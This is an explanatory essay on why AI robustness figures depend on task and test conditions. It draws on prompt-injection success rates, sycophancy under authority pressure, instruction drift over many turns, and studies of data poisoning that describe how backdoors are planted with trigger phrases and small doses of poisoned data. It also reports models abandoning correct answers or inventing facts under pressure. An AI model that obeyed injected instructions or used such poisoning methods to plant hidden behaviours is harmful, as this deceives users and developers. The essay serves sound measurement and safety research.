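# Why robustness properties attributed to a model often turn out to be task-dependent

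## What it means to call a model robust

Robustness is the degree to which an AI model's behaviour stays correct or safe when its input or circumstances change in a specified way. The change, called a perturbation, may be benign, like a paraphrase of a question, or hostile, like a command that an attacker plants in a web page. To measure robustness, researchers apply the perturbation many times and count how often the model fails. The result is a failure rate, or an attack success rate if an attacker causes the failures. Each rate is measured on a particular dataset, a collection of questions or jobs that represents some kind of work, called the task.

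People tend to leave out the dataset when they repeat a robustness figure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, note that safety scores are "often treated as model properties". Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, similarly criticize research on reworded questions for mostly treating robustness as "an inherent property of the model". Developers do this too. Google described Gemini 3 as "our most secure model yet", VentureBeat reported, without publishing separate attack success rates for different kinds of work.

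The release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 shows how this happens. One of the tests concerned prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working, so that the agent obeys it as if the user had given it. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a remark that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. A news article, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, had the model "nearly immune to prompt injections in its own software", with no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. In the system card for Opus 5 (July 2026), the test report that goes with the release, Anthropic broke the results down by kind of work. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against three Claude models, with extended thinking on and extra safeguards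 off:

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Browsing the web | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |

Cherny's description fits the middle row. It also fits a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time, the lowest rate of any model compared. It does not fit browsing, where attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded a quarter as often as attacks on Opus 5. In coding, the three models are too close for the order to mean much. Someone who had seen only the coding row would have thought Mythos 5 about as safe as the other two, but it failed 66 times as often in a browser as in coding. Opus 5's zero in 129 scenarios was achieved with "auto mode", which filters both what the agent reads and what it does. With the filters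 off, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

### A word like "fragile"

The trouble comes from the grammar of "robust", not from anyone reporting a false number. The word looks like "heavy" or "round" but works like "fragile". Philosophers call properties like fragility dispositions, meaning that they consist in how a thing would behave if something happened to it. A glass can therefore be fragile for a century without cracking. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, separates the disposition (fragility) from its manifestation (shattering) and from the circumstance that brings it out (striking).

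Everyday words leave the last two unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls dispositions named this way "conventional" and contrasts them with "canonical" ones, which specify both the trigger and the result, like a disposition to dissolve in water. The short form works as long as everyone fills in the missing parts the same way. "Arsenic is poisonous" normally means poisonous to humans. But a substance that kills dogs and leaves birds unharmed has a disposition to kill dogs and lacks a disposition to kill birds. The word "poisonous" covers both dispositions, rather than a single property that varies by species.

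Robustness might be a different property for each task. It might also be a single property, like fragility, which many philosophers regard as one disposition with many triggers, since the same glass breaks when someone strikes it, twists it or shakes it. We can find out which is true of AI models only by measuring them, because the meaning of the word doesn't settle it. If one trait lies behind all the tests, a model that does better than its rivals on one test should also do better on the others.

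Until that is known, a complete claim has to name the perturbation, the task, the condition and the grader. The condition is everything else that the testers hold fixed, such as the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the surrounding software and the settings. Changing the condition alone can change a result substantially. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reported 2.68% for the same model, with the same number of scenarios and the same attacking tool. For the September tests, the company had left on a filter that passes suspected hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which supplied 57% of the valid responses. The July tests had found Opus 4.8 much easier to attack, so the filter is the most likely reason for the rise.

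The grader is the rule, program or AI model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Its criterion for failure corresponds to "shattering" in the case of fragility, and either can be unclear, as when a glass splits cleanly in two. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count a model as robust on a question if it gives equivalent answers under all 24 presentations of that question. A model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times is perfectly robust under that rule, but it fails every time under a rule that requires correct answers. The result also depends on how the testers combine the grader's decisions. The 2.68% for Opus 5 is a share of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios in the same runs.

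Philosophers disagree about whether a glass wrapped in packing material is still disposed to break when struck. Some hold that it is, and that the packing masks the disposition. Others hold that it is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. Auto mode is like the packing, and either description works for a model as long as the speaker says whether such protection was in place. Some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they can change when only the surroundings change. A key, for example, loses its power to open a front door when the owner changes the lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McKitrick's view that vulnerability is extrinsic, and this fits AI models well, since a model whose internal numbers never change becomes more vulnerable when attackers find a better attack.

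In engineering, *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) similarly treats robustness as relative rather than absolute. It divides any application into a system, a task and an environment, such as a self-driving car, its destination, and the roads and weather. Robustness is relative partly because some tasks are harder, so even a theoretically optimal system would do worse on them. A higher failure rate on a new task may therefore reflect the task's difficulty rather than anything specific to the model.

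### Four claims that share the word

Statements about robustness also differ in what they assert. Four kinds turn up constantly, and evidence that refutes one may leave another untouched.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level | The model fails 10% of the time. | A task within the claim's scope on which the rate is clearly higher or lower |
| Threshold | The model gives way at the fourth step of pressure. | A task on which it gives way at the second step, or still holds at the sixth |
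| Immunity | This attack does not work on the model. | One genuine failure |
| Ranking | Model A is safer than model B. | A task on which A fails more often than B, by more than chance would produce |

A vulnerability threshold, in the second row, is the strength of pressure, or in some studies the amount of bad training data, at which a model is supposed to start failing.

Coverage of Opus 5 contained three of the four kinds of claim. "Least prompt injectable" is a ranking, "nearly immune" is a hedged immunity claim, and 2.0% within 15 attempts is a level. Fixed levels for two models would be enough to rank them, but a ranking doesn't show how safe either model is, since A can be safer than B when both are very unsafe. An immunity claim is the easiest of the four to refute and the hardest to support, because it requires a level of zero everywhere in the claim's scope.

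A company that has already decided to use an agent and is choosing between two suppliers can get by with a ranking of the two agents by robustness. If it is still deciding whether to give any agent access to its customers' records, it needs to know how robust the agent is in absolute terms, on work that resembles its own.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Statisticians have a standard way to work out how much of a score belongs to the model. It treats each score as a sum:

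failure rate of a model on a task = overall mean + model effect + task effect + model-by-task interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average over all models and tasks in the test. The model effect is how far one model's average across tasks lies above or below that mean, and the task effect is the same difference for one task's average across models. Both are main effects, meaning that each depends on one factor alone. The interaction is what remains that depends on the particular combination of model and task. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the identical test.

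Suppose two models, A and B, each sort email and do web research while an attacker tries to mislead them, and the tests are large enough that we can ignore noise.

| | Sorting email | Web research | Model's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Task's average | 15% | 35% | 25% |

The overall mean failure rate is 25%. A's average is 5 points below the mean and B's is 5 points above it, so the model effects are −5 for A and +5 for B. The task effects are −10 for email and +10 for research. For A on email, adding the model and task effects to the mean gives 25 − 5 − 10 = 10%, which is the observed rate. The same calculation gives the observed rate in the other three cells. There is therefore no interaction between model and task. Both models fail 20 points more often on research than on email, and A fails 10 points less often than B on both tasks.

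Now change two of the figures.

| | Sorting email | Web research | Model's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Task's average | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |

A is safer at email and B is safer at research. The overall mean is 22.5%, the model effects are +2.5 for A and −2.5 for B, and the task effects are −7.5 for email and +7.5 for research. This time the sums miss:

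| | Mean + model effect + task effect | Observed | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A on email | 22.5 + 2.5 − 7.5 = 17.5 | 10 | −7.5 |
| A on research | 22.5 + 2.5 + 7.5 = 32.5 | 40 | +7.5 |
| B on email | 22.5 − 2.5 − 7.5 = 12.5 | 20 | +7.5 |
| B on research | 22.5 − 2.5 + 7.5 = 27.5 | 20 | −7.5 |

The interaction is three times the size of the model effect. Model B's failure rate is 20% on both tasks, so someone who tested B alone would conclude that the task made no difference. Yet B's interaction is as large as A's, because an interaction is measured relative to the average. Research is harder on average for this pair of models, and B does not show that increase.

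An interaction can leave the order of the models unchanged. If A failed 10% of the time on email and 30% on research, and B failed 20% and 70%, the interaction would again be 7.5 points in every cell, but A would be safer on both tasks. The order flips only if the interaction shifts the gap between the models by more than the difference between their averages. In the example with the reversal, A's average is 5 points worse than B's. The interaction shifts the gap by 15 points in A's favour on email, making A 10 points better there, and by 15 points in B's favour on research, making A 20 points worse.

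B has the lower average failure rate, 20% to A's 25%, but only because the average counts the tasks equally. If a share w of the work is email, A's overall failure rate is 40 − 30w per cent and B's is 20% whatever the mix, so A becomes the safer model once email makes up more than two-thirds of the work. Philosophers have run into the same difficulty. Manley and Wasserman proposed that one thing is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the relevant cases, which is very close to comparing failure rates. The standing objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody has a good way to say which cases count and for how much.

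Real scores are noisy, and with only one score per cell, we can't tell noise from an interaction between model and task. Separating them requires repeated runs, and estimating the typical size of interactions requires many more than two models and two tasks.

### Two senses of "task-dependent"

"Robustness is task-dependent" can therefore mean that failure rates change from task to task, or that the comparison between models does. In the example without interaction, only the rates change. This is enough to refute a fixed level, since A's rate triples between email and research. It also refutes a fixed threshold. If each step of added pressure raises every failure rate in that example by 10 points, and a model gives way when it fails half the time, then A gives way at step 4 on email and step 2 on research, and B at steps 3 and 1. A outlasts B by one step on both tasks, but neither model has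 a single threshold across tasks. An immunity claim is also vulnerable, because a harder task may produce the first failure. Only an interaction large enough to reverse the order would refute the ranking.

In Anthropic's September results, attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against its predecessor, Fable 5, in all four tests below, but no single success rate describes Fable 5.1. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.07% of attempts on a graphical interface, 2.64% in a browser, 9.26% in coding, and 56.87% in coding after Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. The figures for Fable 5 were 2.50%, 6.04%, 9.70% and 86.87%. The near-tie in coding is weak evidence about either model, because the hacking filter passed 95% of the answered requests for Fable 5.1, and 99% of those for Fable 5, to the older Opus 4.8, so the test came close to comparing Opus 4.8 with itself.

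Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 look like the example with the reversal. The same arithmetic on their July results for the graphical interface and the browser gives model effects of about 0.3 points in either direction and an interaction of about 1.1. The order again differed between the two tasks in September, when Opus 5 had 0.18% and Sonnet 5 had 2.25% on the interface, compared with 2.09% and 0.28% in a revised set of browser scenarios. This case is limited evidence, though, because all of Opus 5's failures on the interface came from one of 14 scenarios, and Sonnet 5's from four, so a different handful of scenarios could have changed the gap. The interface tests also used an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario, while the browser tests used attacks from professional red-teamers with 10 attempts per scenario. Because the perturbation and the task changed together, we cannot tell from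 the figures which one reversed the order.

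## Vulnerability thresholds: a single number for when a model gives way

A threshold claim covers more than a failure rate does, because it predicts what a model will do at every strength of pressure. To find a threshold, researchers put the same questions to a model under weak, moderate and strong pressure, record how often it gives in each time, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

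P(comply) = σ(β(k − k*)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here k is the strength of the pressure and P(comply) is the probability that the model gives in. The threshold, k*, is the pressure at which the part inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%. β controls how steeply the probability rises as pressure increases. With k* = 1 and β = 4, compliance is 12% at k = 0.5, 50% at k = 1 and 88% at k = 1.5. With β = 40, it would rise from 2% to 98% between k = 0.9 and k = 1.1. A program searches for the values of k* and β that make the recorded answers most probable.

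### Seven models and five phrases

In April 2026 an independent researcher, Razikov (2026), in the *Epistemic Curie Benchmark (ECB)*, fitted this curve to seven models. The pressure was a wrong answer credited to an authority. Razikov wrote 40 questions, turned them into 360 prompts per model, and so collected 2,520 measurements. Each kind of authority had its own value of k:

| k | Who supports the wrong answer |
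| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nobody |
| 0.25 | "An expert" |
| 0.50 | A named professor at MIT |
| 0.75 | A named Nobel laureate |
| 1.00 | UNESCO and all national academies |

Razikov offered k* as a robustness score, with higher values meaning more robustness. The fitted k* was 0.68 for Llama 4 Scout, about 1.4 for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Kimi K2, 1.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.79 for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.11 for Llama 3.3 70B.

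The benchmark is named after the Curie temperature, at which a magnet loses its magnetism, and Razikov at first presented the curve as a similar phase transition. A reader, Clara Torres Latorre, objected that this only compared one S-shaped curve with another. Razikov then withdrew the comparison, calling it a "rhetorical analogy", and stopped describing another of the benchmark's scores as a distance to safe artificial general intelligence, but kept the claim that each model has its own sharp threshold.

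The first problem with that claim is the unit. The values of k are labels that Razikov gave to phrases, and nobody has shown that the step from "an expert" to an MIT professor is as large as the step from a Nobel laureate to UNESCO. If Razikov had labelled the last phrase 2 instead of 1, the fitted k* and β would have changed even if every model had given the same answers. Other researchers number their phrases differently. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), for example, uses authority levels from 0 to 3, so a threshold of 2 on that scale can't be compared with a threshold of 2 on Razikov's.

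Llama 4 Scout's threshold can be matched to the benchmark's phrases. The model went along with the invented Nobel laureate 61% of the time, and its fitted curve passes 50% somewhere between the MIT professor and the laureate. That would remain true under any numerical labels that kept the phrases in order. The other six models' thresholds are extrapolations above 1.00, the strongest pressure in the benchmark, so no phrase corresponds to values such as 1.41 or 2.11.

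Extrapolating a logistic curve from below its midpoint is risky. The log-odds of compliance, ln(P / (1 − P)), follow a straight line with slope β that reaches zero at k*. Suppose a model gives in on 1 of 40 questions at k = 0.5 and on 4 of 40 at k = 1. The line through those two points reaches zero at k = 1.75. If the model instead gives in on 2 of 40 at k = 0.5, the line is flatter and reaches zero at k = 2.47. One more failure makes the model look more robust, and the shift of 0.72 is larger than the gap between 1.41 and 2.11 in the benchmark. A fit to all five levels should be steadier, but it would still extrapolate to the half of the curve that nobody observed.

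The scale is also easy to read backwards. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Razikov described models with a higher k* as more sycophantic, but the formula implies the opposite.

### Same model, different questions

Even with a sound unit and strong enough pressure, k* would depend on which questions the testers chose. Razikov's published table has one k* per model across four groups of questions, and the proposal lists a breakdown by field of authority as future work. To see why the breakdown matters, suppose a model gives way around k = 1 on some questions and around k = 2 on others, with β = 4 throughout. Two teams test this model. Four-fifths of one team's questions have a threshold of 1, and four-fifths of the other team's have a threshold of 2.

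| k | Compliance where the threshold is 1 | Compliance where the threshold is 2 | Test with 80% at 1 | Test with 80% at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.2% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 2% | 40% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 12% | 73% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 50% | 89% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 88% | 97% | 90% |

The last two columns are weighted averages of the two before them. For the test with mostly easy-to-sway questions, the pooled curve is

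P(k) = 0.8 σ(4(k − 1)) + 0.2 σ(4(k − 2))

and it reaches 50% at k ≈ 1.12. With the weights swapped it reaches 50% at k ≈ 1.88. The teams would publish thresholds that differ by two-thirds for a model that has not changed at all, and both would have measured correctly.

Pooling the questions also distorts the steepness of the curve. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the midpoint is 1.5, which is not the threshold of any single question, and the curve there is only as steep as a logistic curve with β ≈ 1.7. The ranking of models can also depend on the test. A second model that gives way at 1.5 on every question would rank above the first model on one team's test (1.5 against 1.12) and below it on the other's (1.5 against 1.88). This is the same interaction between model and task as in the email and web-research example, measured in units of pressure instead of percentages.

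The assumption that each question has its own threshold is realistic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to drop a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. They measured the probability that the model assigned to each option in multiple-choice questions, with and without the suggestion. The model's lead on a question is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the suggested answer's. A suggestion removes some of that lead, and they call this reduction the push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

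So a model that assigns 70% probability to the right answer and 10% to the suggested one has a lead of ln 7, or about 1.95. If the split is 45% to 40%, the lead is only 0.12. A push of 1 would change the model's answer in the second case but not in the first. Yao and colleagues point out that a model that changes fewer answers may have started with larger leads, so they compare suggestions only among questions with similar leads. For the same reason, a test with more questions on which the model is nearly undecided will produce a lower k*. Their push is measured in log-odds, while Razikov's k has no real unit. But the push measures a sentence's effect on one particular model, so it can't serve as a common scale of pressure for comparing models.

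A curve can fit the data well without measuring a property of the model. Kim (2026), in *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, gave 60 moral dilemmas to three families of models and looked for responses that "collapsed", meaning that they stopped engaging with both sides of the dilemma. Collapse became more common as the models' output became more random, and the fitted curves explained 93–94% of the variation. But the three people who rated 1,500 of the responses agreed on which ones had collapsed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of about 0.04 to 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim acknowledges that a good fit doesn't resolve this disagreement, and adds that if the pattern vanished once the analysis allowed for differences between scenarios, the slopes would reflect the mix of prompts.

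### Counting turns instead of ranking authorities

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, May 2026) avoids the problem of arbitrary units by measuring pressure as a number of conversation turns. Camassa and Shiller told a model to behave in a certain way, such as answering every question with "USA". They then inserted N earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU" instead, and asked one more question to see whether the model would follow the instruction or continue the pattern. They tested 13 models at 12 values of N from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, instruction and N. The transition point is the first value of N at which the model followed the instruction half the time or less.

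There were two families of instruction. In the fixed-output family, the model had to repeat a set word or sentence whatever the question. In the task-based family it had to write a full response in a certain way, for example by translating into Russian while the earlier turns were in French. These are the transition points for seven of the models:

| | Fixed output | Task-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
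| Llama 3.3 70B | None up to 50 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 1 | 43 |
| Hermes 4 70B, without reasoning | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 gave way after a single contrary turn in one family but lasted longer than every other model in the other. The two Llama models lasted longer in the first family than in the second. Because changing the family raised some transition points and lowered others, no correction for "harder" and "easier" instructions could produce one threshold per model.

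Camassa and Shiller nevertheless describe the ranking as broadly preserved, and for most models it is. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two columns of transition points is about 0.50, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Leaving out GPT-5.2 raises it to about 0.82. A buyer would make the same choice from either column when comparing Hermes 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, but not when comparing GPT-5.2 with Llama 3.3.

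A transition point can also mislead about the family of instructions it was measured on. On the task-based instructions, GPT-5.2's transition point was N = 43 and Llama 3.3's was only 22, yet averaged over all values of N, Llama 3.3 followed the instructions more often, 70% of the time against 57%. GPT-5.2's average must have stayed slightly above one-half over a long range of N. That could happen if it nearly always followed some of the eight instructions and rarely followed others. One sign of this is that GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to mention liking helpfulness 48 percentage points more often than the instruction to mention disliking it.

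The instruction's content affected Claude Opus 4.6 the most. Opus followed the instruction 87% of the time when the fixed output agreed with its training, like "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", and 6% of the time with the opposite statements. Like the pooled midpoints above, its transition point of 16 therefore averages over instructions it followed for most of the test and instructions it abandoned almost at once. For Llama 3.3, the same change of content made a difference of one point.

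To find out why task-based instructions held up better, Camassa and Shiller ran two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question with a single word, so that it engaged with the question but gave a short, repetitive answer. In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random fact on a set topic, such as animals.

| Share of trials in which the model followed the instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
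| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat a fixed word | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about a random fact (two versions) | 40%, 42% | 79%, 94% | 51%, 73% |

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output protects a model and that engaging with the question does little. The results for Gemma 3 and GPT-5.2 support this, but Llama 3.3 did much worse with varied output. They say this is because Llama 3.3 was already close to the maximum on both new tests, though its scores of 51% and 73% are well below it. The safer conclusion is that the effect of varied output depends on the model.

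Several other changes moved the transition points. Letting the model reason before answering raised Hermes 4's transition point from 1 to 31 with fixed outputs and from 1 to 22 with task-based ones. Training on human or AI preferences raised that of an intermediate version of OLMo 3.1 32B from 1 to 3 on task-based instructions, and a further stage of reinforcement learning added nothing. A plain warning that the earlier answers had been inserted helped five of six models follow the instruction, though with only 15 trials per combination. With fixed outputs, asking the model to predict its own behaviour before the last question raised GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction from 10% to 33% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41% to 14%. Sampling the output more randomly barely changed the order of six models.

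### How much bad data it takes

Other thresholds measure how much bad data a model can be trained on before it acquires a fault, so they describe a training process rather than a finished model. This kind of threshold depends on which fault the researchers look for, much as a finished model's threshold depends on the task.

The best-known threshold is about 250 poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained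 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to attack.

The figure of 250 poisoned examples is constant across a twentyfold range of model sizes, but it concerns one behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and another, added during later fine-tuning, that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In both cases the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage. These results extend the principle to other behaviours,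 but they don't show that 250 is the threshold for them. The study left open whether more complex behaviours need more data and whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. When the researchers continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety guardrails.

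Some kinds of damage may have no threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its training data grows. The damage rises smoothly from zero, approximately following a power law whose slope depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similarly gradual rise in a different fault, a preference for a particular named entity. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points at poisoned shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. A researcher who counts a shift of 5 points as a failure would put the threshold between the two lower doses, while one who counts 10 points would put it between the two higher ones. After instruction tuning, the training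 that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the shifts shrank to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. Larger models kept under 15% of the effect, compared with about 40% for this one.

The number 250 appears again in *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025), a study of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output looks unrelated to the trait. Vir and Bhatnagar trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to be sycophantic, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained other copies on between 100 and 8,000 of those sequences. At about 250 sequences, the sycophancy rate jumped to about 94%, which they describe as a sharp phase transition.

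The result probably agrees with that of Souly and colleagues because both teams tested 100 and then 250, with nothing in between, so any threshold in that interval would have appeared as 250. For the same reason, Vir and Bhatnagar could not tell a sudden jump from a steep but steady climb. They defined the breaking point as the first dose at which the sycophancy rate exceeded the original model's by 5%, and they used a program that compares the similarity of sentences to do the grading. Even in their data, the sharp threshold applies only to sycophancy. In the same poisoned models, scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness declined progressively, especially beyond 500 sequences.

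In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each from a single field (coding, finance, health or law) and with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the examples correct. They measured the model's accuracy in that field and its emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad data to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They conclude that at least half of the data must be correct for accuracy and alignment to recover.

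Ouyang and colleagues' own results don't support a common threshold at one-half. In finance, health and law, accuracy rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. In coding it rose more gradually. Misalignment became noticeable in the first three fields only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and incorrect coding data had no effect on it in any proportion. They also describe small amounts of error inconsistently, calling the effects of 10–25% incorrect data insignificant in one place but reporting in another that it made dangerous and misaligned outputs ten times as common. They use GPT-4o without any fine-tuning as the comparison point for perfect data, so part of the gap between that point and the result for 90% correct data could come from the fine-tuning itself.

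### When more clean data makes things worse

All these thresholds assume that a larger dose of bad data has at least as much effect as a smaller one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where that is false. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones written for other users, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

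They then fixed the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The German rate rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% at a share of 30%, then fell back to 0% when every example was poisoned. The rate therefore crosses 20%, for example, once on the way up and again on the way down. The logistic curve only rises, so it can't describe this result, and there is no single share above which the training fails.

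The proposed explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name Michael and the job of continuing a number sequence always occur together. The model has no way to tell which of them goes with German, and it is easier for training to attach German to the job. In ordinary conversation nobody asks for number sequences, so no German appears. Clean lists show the same job without the German influence, which leaves the name as the thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that shows up in conversations mentioning the name is

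L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the job and to the name, respectively. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. Without clean examples, L can never exceed a/(a + c), again about 3%, however many poisoned examples there are.

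Experiments partly support this. With no clean data, Qwen3-8B gave at most 4% German answers, even after a twentyfold increase in poisoned lists. With unrelated clean data (q = 0), it gave none. But another small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, which the formula doesn't explain. Qwen3-8B also still had a minimum dose. Given 100,000 clean lists, it needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to answer in German. That is a threshold in the ordinary sense, but it holds for one model, one trait and one quantity of a particular kind of clean data.

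Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with other traits, including a 19th-century persona learned from old bird names and misaligned answers learned from examples of cheating on tests. They tested only fine-tuning, on two small language models and a small image classifier, so it isn't known whether the effect occurs when developers train a large model from scratch. The finding doesn't contradict the figure of 250 documents, because Souly and colleagues always trained on plenty of clean data and could not have seen what the poison does alone. It matters most for developers who check a suspect batch of data by training a model on that batch alone, since that check would have shown no effect for the 5,000 lists.

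## Immunity: what an absence of failures shows

Some models never reach a threshold within the range of a test, like Llama 3.3 70B with Camassa and Shiller's fixed-output instructions. This doesn't show that they are immune, because they may have a threshold outside that range.

Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, made such a claim about Anthropic's models. Kumar gave 11 models 291 tasks that test whether a model recognizes the limits of what it can answer. Depending on the task, the model had to notice that a question had no answer, ask what an ambiguous request meant, or find the error in a proposed solution. To apply pressure, Kumar added a closing line that told the model to do the opposite, for example to answer every question with a letter and never refuse. Some prompts also included a system message that threatened the model with shutdown.

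With both the threat and the closing line, accuracy fell by 11.9 to 30.2 percentage points in eight of the 11 models. The threat alone did almost nothing. The closing line alone, under a harmless system message, lowered the accuracy of the same eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 1.3 points under full pressure and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.2, so Kumar classed both as immune. (Gemma 2 2B didn't fall either, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with, and Kumar put it in a class of its own.)

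The 1.3 points are an average over three quite different results. Under pressure, Sonnet 4.6 did 1.0 point better on questions that might have no answer and 1.3 points better at finding errors, but 20.2 points worse at asking for clarification. Clarification made up 99 of the 873 responses in each condition, so the large fall almost disappeared from the total:

(399 × (−1.0) + 375 × (−1.3) + 99 × 20.2) / 873 ≈ 1.3

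Haiku 4.5 lost 14.1 points on clarification tasks, and Sonnet's score also fell. Kumar reports both falls and calls clarification the one kind of task where Anthropic's training gives only incomplete protection. There were only 33 different clarification tasks, each run three times, so the sizes of the falls are uncertain. But Sonnet's fall is too large to be explained by chance, which is enough to refute the claim of immunity across the three kinds of task.

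### From invented countries to invented drugs

In a follow-up, the same researcher asked eight models about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Zynthoria". The right response is to decline, and the resistance rate is the share of responses that do. The system prompt applied one of five levels of pressure, here with the average resistance on geography questions:

| Level | Instruction | Resistance |
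| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None, beyond being a helpful assistant | 87.6% |
| 2 | Try to answer even if uncertain | 90.7% |
| 3 | Give direct answers and don't say "I don't know" | 64.7% |
| 4 | Always answer, without exception | 53.7% |
| 5 | Models that refuse face shutdown | 51.5% |

The researcher sorted the models into three tiers, "immune", "threshold" and "vulnerable". The researcher then repeated the test with fictional drugs, court cases and hardware to see whether the tiers would hold on other subjects.

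| | Tier | Geography, level 1 | Geography, level 4 | Medicine, law and technology, level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Immune | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Threshold | 84.4% | 51.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Vulnerable | 66.7% | 34.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Vulnerable | 98.3% | 31.1% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vulnerable | 64.4% | 31.1% | 57.1% |
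| Mistral Large | Vulnerable | 97.8% | 35.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Vulnerable | 100% | 14.3% | 57.1% |

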